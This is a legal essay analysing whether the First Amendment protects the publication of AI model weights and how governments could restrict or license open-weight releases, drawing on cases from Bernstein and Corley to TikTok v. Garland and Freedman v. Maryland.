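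He illustrates the point by printing the source code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can quickly understand the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it with other software.

Rozenshtein argues that weights do not qualify for First Amendment coverage just because researchers learn from analysing them. He uses an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr published soon after *Junger*. The best way to explain a new kind of padlock may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart, since a written description would teach much less. But everything conveys information about itself in this way. Robbing a bank teaches someone how to rob a bank, and kicking someone in the shins shows them what a kick in the shins is. If that were enough for coverage, the First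 Amendment would apply to every object and every act. Krause used the robbery and the kick to make the same point in her own opinion.

Like Rozenshtein, *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concludes that releasing model weights is conduct, not speech. It argues that weights are predominantly functional and that people do not use them as a medium of communication. It treats whether people have a right to receive a model's outputs as a separate question.

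The argument is convincing about how most people use most models, but it is weaker under the Third Circuit's test than under Rozenshtein's. Rozenshtein asks which role is greater, and Trevino and Nikolich ask what weights predominantly are. A file that people mostly run but sometimes use to communicate would fail either test. Krause excluded purely functional code, so a court could still find coverage for such a file under Krause's opinion if the restriction burdened the communicative use. Rozenshtein also writes that weights function "solely" as machine instructions, and later that they "primarily" do. Only the "primarily" claim is easy to defend, and it leaves room for exceptions.

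His account of object code is also open to question. He says that courts have wisely avoided repeating the trial court's view in *Bernstein* that sending someone object code is protected expression. Krause, however, reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer shares it with another. If she is right, a file is not excluded just because it is written for a machine. A developer claiming protection for weights would still have to overcome *Corley*'s reasoning, which was that a person can understand object code.

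Unreadability cannot be the whole test for whether weights count as speech. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, but a state could not ban a protest song for being stored as numbers. A music file, however, reproduces a work that somebody composed, whereas a model generates outputs that its developer never wrote and often never foresaw. Rozenshtein considers the similar case of video games and argues that the right belongs to the user. The government could not ban the sale of a game even if the object code were not itself speech, because the ban would stop people from playing. He thinks this gives people at most a right to use a model, and most people already do that through services that never give them the weights.

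### Weights as information

The government heard the opposing view in 2024, when the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for comments on open weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment, supported by digital rights groups and prominent academics, warning that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and hinder scientific dialogue. They relied on the cases about source code. Rozenshtein wrote his article in reply, and he referred readers to a draft by Doni Bloomfield for another analysis. The comment was worded cautiously, since the groups predicted only what courts might find, and a law can implicate the First Amendment without violating it.

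A more ambitious argument would protect weights without comparing them to source code. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a state law that barred pharmacies from selling data on doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech within the meaning of the First Amendment. In *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, Blackman (2020), who is also one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, draws on this remark to argue that the First Amendment protects data, including files for printing guns. If all data is speech, so are weights, because a weights file is data.

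Defense Distributed made this argument in the Third Circuit, and Krause rejected it, pointing out that the remark in *Sorrell* was not part of the holding. The Supreme Court had said there was a strong argument that prescription data was speech, but it decided the case by assuming the data was a mere commodity. It struck down the law because the state had discriminated by viewpoint and was trying to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its goals.

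Her reading denies Defense Distributed most of what it wanted from *Sorrell*, but it still helps AI developers. If a law that restricts only a commodity can be unconstitutional, a government that blocked a model because it disliked the political opinions in its answers could lose in court even if weights are not speech. A rule that applied to any model able to help make a pathogen would not raise the same problem.

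The plaintiffs also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a telephone call between union leaders about their bargaining strategy, and other people later passed the recording on. The Supreme Court treated passing it on as pure speech, like handing out a pamphlet, because the purpose was to let the recipient know what the speakers had said. Krause stressed both that purpose and the fact that the call concerned a public issue. A recording stored on a computer is a string of numbers, so *Bartnicki* shows that the form of a file matters less than why people pass it on. Most people who download weights want a machine that will do work for them, whereas someone who listens to a recorded call wants to know what was said.

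Scientific data provides a better comparison. Hardly anyone can learn much by reading the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, but scientists publish such output, and it would be odd if the state could suppress it freely. Rozenshtein concedes that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the model's training data, but he answers that people mainly use them to make a computer act, not as a description of anything. This is true of the average downloader, but a seismologist's data can also have practical uses, such as guiding an oil company's drills. The comparison works for people who study the model itself, and whether a court would accept it may depend on how many of them there are and what else the weights can be used for.

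### A company, a scholar and a protester

Krause's first factor, technical nature, counts against coverage for all weights files. They are not source code, and they are harder to understand than most object code. An ordinary program's object code is usually compiled from readable source code, so a government can restrict the running version without restricting the explanation. Weights have no equivalent readable source, and the training code shows how the developer produced them but not what they contain. A researcher could argue that this favors coverage, since there is no more readable document to publish instead. Krause acknowledged that some files may not fit neatly into the distinction between source and object code. The other four factors depend on who releases the weights and why.

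When a company posts the weights of a capable model so that businesses can build products on it, most users load the file onto a server and send it requests without ever examining the numbers. In *Corley*'s terms, the company is mainly giving instructions to a machine and providing the machine's user with a tool for writing, programming and answering questions. The company does communicate with engineers, but through its technical report, documentation and source code, all of which it could publish without the weights. On this evidence, the release probably falls outside the First Amendment.

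The company's best reply is that the weights carry out its expressive choices. A concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media, which Defense Distributed also cites, accepts that an algorithm may just implement a person's expressive choice about what to show people. A developer's choices about a model's tone, refusals and treatment of political questions are similar. This argument is plausible for a model built to present a particular outlook, but much weaker for the abilities that governments worry about most. A company that trains a model to find flaws in software is giving it a skill, not communicating a message. Users of an open model can also remove the company's choices by fine-tuning it.

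Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. Suppose a university group trains a model, finds the part that makes it give false answers, and publishes the weights with a paper so that other groups can check the result. Those groups examine the weights as well as run them. Specialists are communicating with each other to support a scientific claim, which is much closer to what happened in *Bernstein*, where cryptographers shared source code to test and review each other's ideas.

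Kerr's padlock is still a difficulty, because if the weights teach other researchers only how that particular model works, they resemble a lock handed over for inspection. The group could answer that the file supports its general claim about how models come to give false answers. But evidence for a claim is not always speech. A biologist who publishes a paper may send colleagues a sample of the bacteria she studied so that they can check her work, but few lawyers would call the bacteria an expression of her findings. Weights are easier to defend as speech than bacteria because they consist entirely of information, but harder to defend than the source code in *Bernstein*, which stated the author's idea in a language his readers understood.

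On balance, the academic has a respectable case for First Amendment coverage, provided the complaint details who will study the file and what they will learn from it. The case is stronger if the research needs these particular weights. A group that could demonstrate the same finding on a small, weak model would have trouble explaining how the law burdened its communication by stopping it from posting a frontier model.

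Suppose an activist posts a model's weights to defy a new licensing law and announces that nobody should need the state's permission to share numbers. This is a political message to the public and its government, and many people would understand it without downloading anything. But the message comes from the act of posting, not from the file, which would contain the same numbers if a company had released it for profit. Krause's factors mostly concern what people communicate through code, so they don't fit this case well. The activist would do better to rely on the cases about symbolic conduct, in which people have expressed an opinion by doing something that normally expresses nothing.

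Those cases also set limits. Krause quotes the Supreme Court's view that conduct does not count as speech just because the person doing it intends to express an idea. Otherwise a smuggler could claim free speech protection by calling the smuggling a protest against customs duties. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to weights released as a true protest, but he expects the government to win if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts no more expression than it needs to. A rule aimed at the model's abilities would leave the protest largely intact, since the activist could make the same point in a speech or an article.

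The First Amendment could therefore cover the academic but not the company, even if the government applied the same ban on the same file to both. This follows from Krause's focus on the particular use that a law burdens, but the distinction would be hard to maintain, because once the academic posts the weights publicly, the company's customers and any criminals can download them too. A judge who found that the First Amendment covered the academic would have to consider those other downloaders when deciding whether the restriction was justified.

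## The speech rights of people who use a model

A developer who cannot show that weights are speech can still invoke the speech rights of people who want to use them. A journalist may draft articles with a model, and a student may ask one to explain a court ruling. If the government keeps the model from them, it burdens their writing and reading. This argument succeeds only if the First Amendment protects what people do with models and a ban on releasing weights interferes with those uses.

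### Ink, video games and a Chinese magazine

The best precedent about a tool of expression is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper used in newspapers. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax but began to tax their ink and paper in 1971. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year. Only 11 publishers then owed anything, and the owner of the *Minneapolis Star* paid about two-thirds of the total. Although blank paper expresses nothing, the state had singled out the press, and then a few newspapers within it, so it had to show that the burden was necessary to achieve an overriding interest. Its need for revenue was not enough, because it could have taxed businesses generally. The justices did not accuse the legislature of bad motives, but they thought that the power to single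 out newspapers was itself a threat.

This gives users of AI only limited help, because the Court also said that newspapers must obey economic regulations that apply to everyone. People use models for accounting and programming as well as for writing, so a law about models does not single out the press the way a tax on newsprint does. A law limited to frontier models would affect only a few developers, just as Minnesota's exemption left only a few newspapers paying its tax. But the government could justify that limit by pointing to what frontier models can do, whereas Minnesota said only that it wanted an equitable tax.

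In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that California violated the First Amendment by forbidding shops to sell or rent violent video games to minors. The majority reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. It added in a footnote that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech, because otherwise a state could let people write books but forbid anyone to print or sell them. Users of AI could make the same argument against a law that let companies train models but not distribute them.

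The comparison is imperfect because nobody writes a model's answers in advance. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as something familiar.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) protects readers' own First Amendment rights. A federal law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it. When the Post Office detained a *Peking Review* addressed to the pamphlet publisher Corliss Lamont, he sued instead of returning the card to request delivery. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him on the narrow ground that the government may not make people ask in writing for their own mail. The justices expected the requirement to deter readers, such as teachers without tenure who feared for their jobs.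 In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan stressed that the addressees were asserting their own right to receive the material, so the Court did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda.

Users' rights matter for Chinese models because Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights of its own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Barrett's Netchoice Concurrence Raises Questions Relevant to TikTok Case* quotes Justice Barrett's statement that foreign companies located abroad do not have such rights. An American who wants to run Moonshot's K3 could still rely on *Lamont*.

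That right has limits. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market, because China might collect data on American users. The same worry applies to a chatbot hosted in China, but someone who runs K3's weights on an American server does not have to send data to China. To restrict the weights, the government would need another reason, such as their usefulness for hacking. If its reason was that K3 repeats the Communist Party's opinions, *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle. *Lamont* might also be an obstacle to making Americans report their use of Chinese models. However, the proposal officials were discussing in November concerned companies, which have less to fear from reporting than individuals such as schoolteachers.

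### Whether a model's answers are speech

People wrote the *Peking Review*, so *Lamont* does not settle whether there is a right to receive text that no person wrote. Barrett raised a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, but the Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. In her concurrence, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, Barrett imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if the tool decides what is hateful. She thought the technology might weaken the connection between the removal and anyone's right to decide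 what to say. She did not answer her question, which was about moderating posts rather than chatbots.

Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, relied on that passage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother had sued the company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that it would violate the public's right to receive speech. She refused. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

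These two findings are hard to reconcile, since a right to receive speech is worth little if the output isn't speech. Conway seems to have postponed the question. MLex, a legal news service, reports that she told the company to prove its point with evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, overstates the ruling by presenting it as a finding that the outputs are not protected. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech group, objects that the order took too narrow a view of output and misused Barrett's concurrence.

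The parties later settled, according to *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold lists two other 2025 decisions that relied on the concurrence, one from the Ninth Circuit and one from a North Carolina court. Both concern social media, so neither decides whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. He thinks a test of human choice is unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in a large library, yet the First Amendment protects both the paintings and the library. He adds that people who sue over a chatbot's words are themselves claiming that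 the words influenced someone.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, mostly argues a version of the claim that weights are the publisher's own expression. He describes a language model as data that encodes a collection of human speech, which people chose and weighted, and he would apply strict scrutiny to laws against distributing it. He calls the questions about inputs and outputs "still mostly theoretical", and he thinks existing law would support a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. His position therefore gives users little protection of their own.

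Atkinson and colleagues take the opposite view because a model has no intentions. They compare its output to paint spilled on a sheet of paper, or to a rock in which a visitor finds a message about life. A city may remove the rock, because the meaning came from the visitor. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in *Garcia* and pointed out that copyright law also denies protection to content that no human created.

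Precedent alone doesn't resolve the dispute for either side. Barthold admits that the propaganda in *Lamont* came from human beings, and his Pollock example also involves a person, since Pollock intended to make a painting. But the rock is a poor comparison for a model's answer to a question about tax law, because the answer draws on what many people have written and responds to what the user asked. The copyright comparison is also weak, because copyright rewards authors, and a reader can have an interest in a text that nobody owns.

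Atkinson and colleagues also reject the argument that a model deserves protection as a tool for writing and research. Pens and laptops have no First Amendment rights, they say, and a sculptor who could carve marble impressively with a machine gun has no unrestricted right to one. That is true, but in *Minneapolis Star* the rights belonged to the publishers, and the state interfered with those rights by taxing the paper and ink the publishers needed. Atkinson and colleagues accept a similar point when a law improperly stifles what users say with a model's help. For such laws they propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, because they think the ordinary test, which requires only a legitimate reason, is too easy for the government to pass.

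Both sides would therefore make the government justify some restrictions on models, though they disagree about how strong the justification must be. Both positions are harder to apply to a model that acts. Someone who reads a model's explanation of a software flaw is receiving information, but someone who sends an agent to break into a hospital's network receives little except the results, and the agent's commands to the hospital's computers are not addressed to any reader. A right to receive information therefore gives a user a much weaker claim to use a model in this way.

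### From the answers to the weights

Even if people have a right to a model's answers, they may not have a right to its weights. Rozenshtein replies that most people already use models through hosted services, but the strength of that reply depends on the law's purpose. Atkinson and colleagues note that under intermediate scrutiny, a law must leave people ample alternative channels of communication. A hosted model is a good alternative for most purposes. But if the government restricts weights because it dislikes a model's output, the availability of a hosted version does much less to justify the restriction. In *Lamont*, the government lost after arguing that the law caused only inconvenience, since anyone who returned the card would get the magazine.

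Some users have reasons to want the weights rather than a hosted service. A lawyer with a client's confession, or a reporter with a source's documents, may not want to send them to an AI company. *Lamont* gives these users some support, because the justices worried about readers who would have to identify themselves. But those readers had to identify themselves to the government, and the First Amendment does not stop a private company from keeping records of its customers. *Lamont* would be a much closer comparison if the law left users only hosted services and required those services to report lawful conversations to officials.

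Users could also cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. Barthold relies on this case but concedes it may be more about privacy in the home than about a right to information. He also notes that the Court has refused to extend it to child sexual abuse material.

Privacy is a stronger reason to allow small open models than to release every frontier model. Hardly anyone can run K3 at home, and a lawyer who rents a server for it must trust the server's owner. She could instead put a confession into a smaller model on her own computer, which a rule confined to frontier models would still allow. Atkinson and colleagues argue that nobody is entitled to the very best tool for creating speech. That argument is fair as long as the smaller model does the job tolerably well, but it would be less convincing if private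 users were left with models that were useless for serious work.

Other users want to escape a provider's content rules. A novelist may need a cruel scene that a hosted model refuses to write, and a historian may want help analysing extremist propaganda. They cannot use the First Amendment to force the provider to help, because the amendment restricts the government, and *Moody* suggests that the provider's own choices may be expressive. They can object that a government ban on open weights would leave them with only the companies' rules. This complaint is fairly weak as long as providers' rules differ, since a novelist refused by one service can try another.

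If every provider refused the same lawful topic, Rozenshtein's reply would fail for that topic, and users' case against a ban on open weights would depend partly on why the providers refused. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not make booksellers liable for obscene books without showing that they knew what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such liability would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold applies this to AI companies and argues that if the state frightens them into refusing lawful requests, it restricts what their users can read. A state that caused the refusals and also banned open weights would have blocked both ways of getting a model's help with the topic. If the companies had all refused for commercial reasons, users would have a weaker case, though they could still object that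 the ban removed their only alternative.

Even if every provider refused to discuss a topic, people could usually still learn about it from books and human experts. The topics that all providers refuse are also likely to include those that made the government want to restrict weights. A security engineer may have a lawful reason to ask for working attack code, but a model that gave it to her would also give it to a criminal. Her need is a reason to draw the restriction narrowly or to give people like her another form of access, but it does not by itself give everyone a right to the weights.

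Researchers who study a model's internals have the best answer to Rozenshtein, because a service that returns only text does not let them examine the weights. Suppose an American political scientist wants to know whether a Chinese developer has trained its model to avoid certain subjects. Paradis cites a report that developers in China remove problematic material from training data and keep lists of sensitive keywords, such as "Winnie the Pooh". She might find the gaps by questioning a hosted version, but the weights could help her work out how the model produces them. She wants to learn about political censorship from a foreign source, much as Lamont wanted to read a foreign magazine.

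Her claim is still narrower than a right to public release. A developer could let her examine the weights on its own computers, or a university could hold a copy for approved researchers. Either arrangement would be enough for many models. Access controlled by the developer would suit her less well, because the developer could withdraw permission once it saw what she was looking for.

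## When dangerous publication can be punished or licensed

Even if a court decides that the First Amendment covers model weights, the government could still restrict them in some circumstances. American law lets it punish certain dangerous speech after publication and, more rarely, require permission beforehand. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Whether a restriction would survive in court depends mainly on the government's reason for it and on whether officials act before or after release.

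### Incitement, instruction and intent

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he told a 1964 rally that the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. The Court reversed his conviction. Under its test, a state can punish someone who urges an angry crowd to burn down a nearby shop, but not someone who only says that the revolution must come some day.

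In Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that AI output is speech, that existing models pose no imminent danger, and that nearly all AI regulation is therefore unconstitutional, though he expects the Supreme Court to side with the government. But the Court devised the imminence requirement for advocacy, where other people usually have time to argue back before anyone acts, and developers who release weights do not normally urge anyone to commit a crime. Volokh points out in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 law review article, that instructions appeal more to planners than to impulsive criminals. A recipe for a sophisticated bomb is at least as dangerous months before an attack as it is the day before.

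The best-known case about instructions concerns a murder manual, *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and eight-year-old son so that Horn would receive the $2 million the boy had won for injuries that left him paralysed. Perry used the book to prepare, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting murder. Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* recounts that Paladin surprisingly agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended the book to train professional murderers. Its only defence was that the First Amendment protected such training.

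The trial judge accepted that claim, but the Fourth Circuit reversed his decision in 1997. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* explains that the appeals judges distinguished abstract teaching that violence is right, which *Brandenburg* protects, from preparing people to commit it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands but binds only courts in the Fourth Circuit.

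No AI company is likely to make Paladin's admission, and without it the relatives would have had to prove what the publisher intended. The Fourth Circuit expected that plaintiffs would almost never have such evidence against ordinary publishers and broadcasters. A developer may foresee that some criminal will download its model and still not want to assist a crime.

Congress drew a similar line in a 1999 statute on bomb-making, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* reproduces part of it. The statute makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it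 that way. A website operator pleaded guilty to the first offence in 2002.

A company that publicly posts a general-purpose model commits neither offence merely because it knows that a few of its million downloaders may be terrorists. The law could apply to someone who fine-tuned an open model on toxin recipes and posted it to a forum of would-be poisoners with a note encouraging them, because that person would have shown an intent that the original developer lacked.

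Legislators and judges rely on intent because much dangerous information has lawful uses. If general knowledge of the risk were enough for guilt, publishers of chemistry textbooks and researchers who report software flaws would have to worry about prosecution. Volokh nevertheless doubts that intent is the right test. Judges and juries must guess at a speaker's purpose, and someone who publishes catastrophically dangerous information may have no wish to help criminals. People sometimes repost forbidden material, for example, only to protest against censorship.

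He proposes instead that the First Amendment should not protect speech that substantially helps people commit crimes in three situations:

1. The speaker tells a few people whom he knows to be likely criminals.
2. The speaker publishes something with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords.
3. The speech helps people do extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

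Only the exception for extraordinary harm is likely to help much in restricting a general-purpose model, since the developer publishes it to everybody and most of its uses are lawful. Volokh supports that exception tentatively. He expects it to be hard to define, thinks it would almost certainly suppress some valuable speech, and worries that it would lead to wider restrictions. He also points out that suppressing one copy of a widely available text does little to stop criminals. A developer could use the same argument to defend a release that adds little to what existing models offer.

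His analysis may not apply to weights. He set aside the dispute over source code, noting that courts might treat a restriction on code as aimed at what a computer does with the code. His exceptions would then still cover a written description of the code, which is dangerous because people can understand it. By the same reasoning, if a government persuades a court that weights are dangerous only when a computer runs them, it may not need an exception for dangerous speech.

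An essay that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in January 2026 suggests a more uniform approach, in which federal courts would look for serious social harm, or an obvious potential for it, in every crime committed through speech. Prosecutors then couldn't avoid the First Amendment by charging solicitation instead of incitement. This would protect developers of fairly harmless models, but it would do little for a developer whose model could help someone start an epidemic.

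Volokh sees no reason to allow damages for speech that the state could not punish as a crime. The threat of losing a house may silence a speaker almost as effectively as the threat of prison. Speakers also receive only part of the benefit of the valuable information they publish, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage too much valuable speech. But people with little money have less reason to fear a lawsuit. Volokh reports that Paladin's liability made *Hit Man* easier to obtain, because people who did not fear a lawsuit posted free copies online. Anyone who had downloaded a model could also post copies after its developer withdrew it.

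### Choosing between intermediate and strict scrutiny

If no exception for dangerous speech applies, a court considers whether the restriction depends on what the speech communicates. A ban on cannabis advertisements does, so it is content-based, whereas a nighttime volume limit on all loudspeakers is content-neutral. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral ones.

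Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and that it does not restrict substantially more speech than that interest requires. The government need not choose the least restrictive method. Under strict scrutiny, the interest must be compelling and the restriction must be narrowly tailored, which normally means that no less restrictive method would work. The government often, but not always, loses under strict scrutiny.

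Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues for applying intermediate scrutiny to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because a capability-based rule concerns what the weights do. The bill would have required frontier model developers either to show that they could reasonably exclude certain extreme hazards or to take precautions that would probably rule out open release. The article compares such a rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which would be lawful even if it stopped protesters from burning effigies. Officials could still violate the First Amendment by rejecting safety certificates unread or by deliberately setting a standard that nobody could meet.

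Another Lawfare essay calls language models "pure speech" and would apply strict scrutiny. Its position is strongest when testers judge a model by reading its answers. If a model fails because it explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the government seems to be blocking it for what it communicates. A developer who retrains the model to pass might also change its answers on unrelated subjects, because nobody fully understands how training affects a model's behaviour.

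*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours requiring government approval for dangerous models and advises lawmakers to prepare for either level of scrutiny. It is a useful guide to the case law, but not a settled legal opinion. The project's summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), includes a note that the analysis is a starting point and lies outside the supervising team's area of expertise.

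Two Supreme Court decisions suggest different answers to whether a rule about a model's abilities is content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court held that a rule about billboards was not content-based merely because an official had to read a sign to apply it. By analogy, a rule about abilities is not necessarily content-based because someone must read a model's answers to measure them. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American organisation wanted to teach two terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, and a federal ban prohibited giving such groups training and expert advice. The Court treated the ban as content-based in that situation because its application depended on whether the organisation taught a specific skill or passed on specialised knowledge.

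Mark and Scher stress that the government still won in *Holder* without showing that either group was about to attack the United States, and they think the same reasoning would let it act against future biological attacks. But the law in *Holder* applied to people who worked with designated terrorist groups, and it left them free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for the public is not working with anyone who misuses them. *Holder* therefore helps the government show that its interest is compelling, but it does not show that a ban on public release is narrowly tailored.

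The level of scrutiny may also differ between hacking and biology, because a rule about an agent's hacking resembles a rule about a machine, whereas a rule about a chatbot's advice on pathogens is closer to the restriction on teaching in *Holder*. Courts seem more likely to choose intermediate scrutiny if legislators define the danger by what people can do with the model. A list of forbidden biological subjects would invite strict scrutiny.

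### National security after TikTok

In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a national security law, assuming without deciding that the forced sale of the app raised a First Amendment issue. The government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with the content of the videos, so the Court treated it as content-neutral. The government also feared that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, a concern that would have been harder to separate from content. The Court did not need to rule on that concern because it thought Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

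The decision helps a government that wants to restrict the release of model weights. The Court gave considerable weight to official predictions about national security and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. It also rejected the complaint that other apps collect similar information, since Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. Under intermediate scrutiny, then, a developer could not defeat a restriction on release merely by pointing out that some dangerous models remain available elsewhere.

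But the justices called their ruling narrow, and it depended heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the app. An American company that publishes its own model raises no such concern. Even for K3, the worry about hacking has little to do with Chinese ownership. TikTok could also have stayed on the market by changing owners, whereas a developer whose model failed a safety test might have to remove some of the abilities that made the model worth releasing.

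### Stopping publication in advance

If a government waits to punish a release, people may already have copied the weights. It could instead forbid the release beforehand, but courts are most suspicious of that kind of order. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges permanently shut newspapers for publishing scandalous and defamatory material. The majority thought that people defamed by a newspaper should sue it afterwards. It allowed a few exceptions, and suggested that in wartime the government could stop a paper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

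Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government lost six to three. In a short opinion, the Court said only that the government had not justified the restraint, and each justice wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart refused to stop publication because he could not say that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher treat these words as the Court's own standard, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. White also suggested that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication, even though it could not stop them from publishing.

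*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for a dangerous technical file. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, partly to show that government secrecy was pointless. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. Judge Robert Warren doubted that readers could build such a bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He temporarily blocked publication because wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which would destroy free speech too. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court reviewed his decision.

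Warren's reasoning supports restrictions on weights in one respect, since he did not require anyone at the magazine to have a criminal purpose. He also thought that merely speeding up a weapons programme could be enough, which resembles the concern about uplift. But everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb could do, while Mark and Scher admit that in 2025 the government had no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The later hack of Hugging Face, which the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* links to a loss of control at OpenAI, is an example of real damage through hacking, but it is not evidence that an open model could help a novice start an epidemic.

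The case also shows how briefly secrecy can last. Once the rival newspaper had printed its letter, an order against the magazine served no purpose. The government would face the same problem if it stopped an American company from publishing weights shortly before a foreign company released an equally capable model.

### Licences and Freedman's safeguards

Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as the orders in those newspaper cases, from administrative ones, meaning licensing schemes. They think a system for classifying AI research would produce classic restraints, which the government could justify only with hard evidence of the kind of damage Stewart described. They count a requirement to get approval before releasing weights as an administrative restraint, and think courts would probably allow it if it included procedural safeguards.

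The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state censors first. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing procedure itself was unfair. The Court required the following:

1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
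2. The censor may hold up a film only briefly while waiting for the court.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher add to these the need for clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, which the Court has required in other cases. They also note that some content-neutral permit schemes need not follow *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court exempted a city's permit requirement for large park events, but still required adequate standards and effective judicial review. If judges regarded a capability test as content-neutral, Congress could therefore leave it to the developer, rather than the agency, to go to court.

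The distinction between classic and administrative restraints is useful for drafting a law, but a developer who never gets a licence is in much the same position as *The Progressive*. A fair procedure is also not enough by itself. Maryland's censors could lawfully refuse only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones, and *Freedman* concerned the procedure for identifying them. If courts treat weights as protected speech, an agency that follows every procedural rule must still show that its reason for refusing a model passes the right level of scrutiny, or that the model falls within an exception for dangerous speech.

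In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights. This is sensible because, if a court later ruled that weights are speech, a law with *Freedman*'s safeguards could survive, while one without them might fall immediately. The safeguards also address the distrust of officials that leads many people to oppose licensing. Their main drawback is the time and legal work they would require of the agency, which would have to be ready to defend each refusal with evidence.

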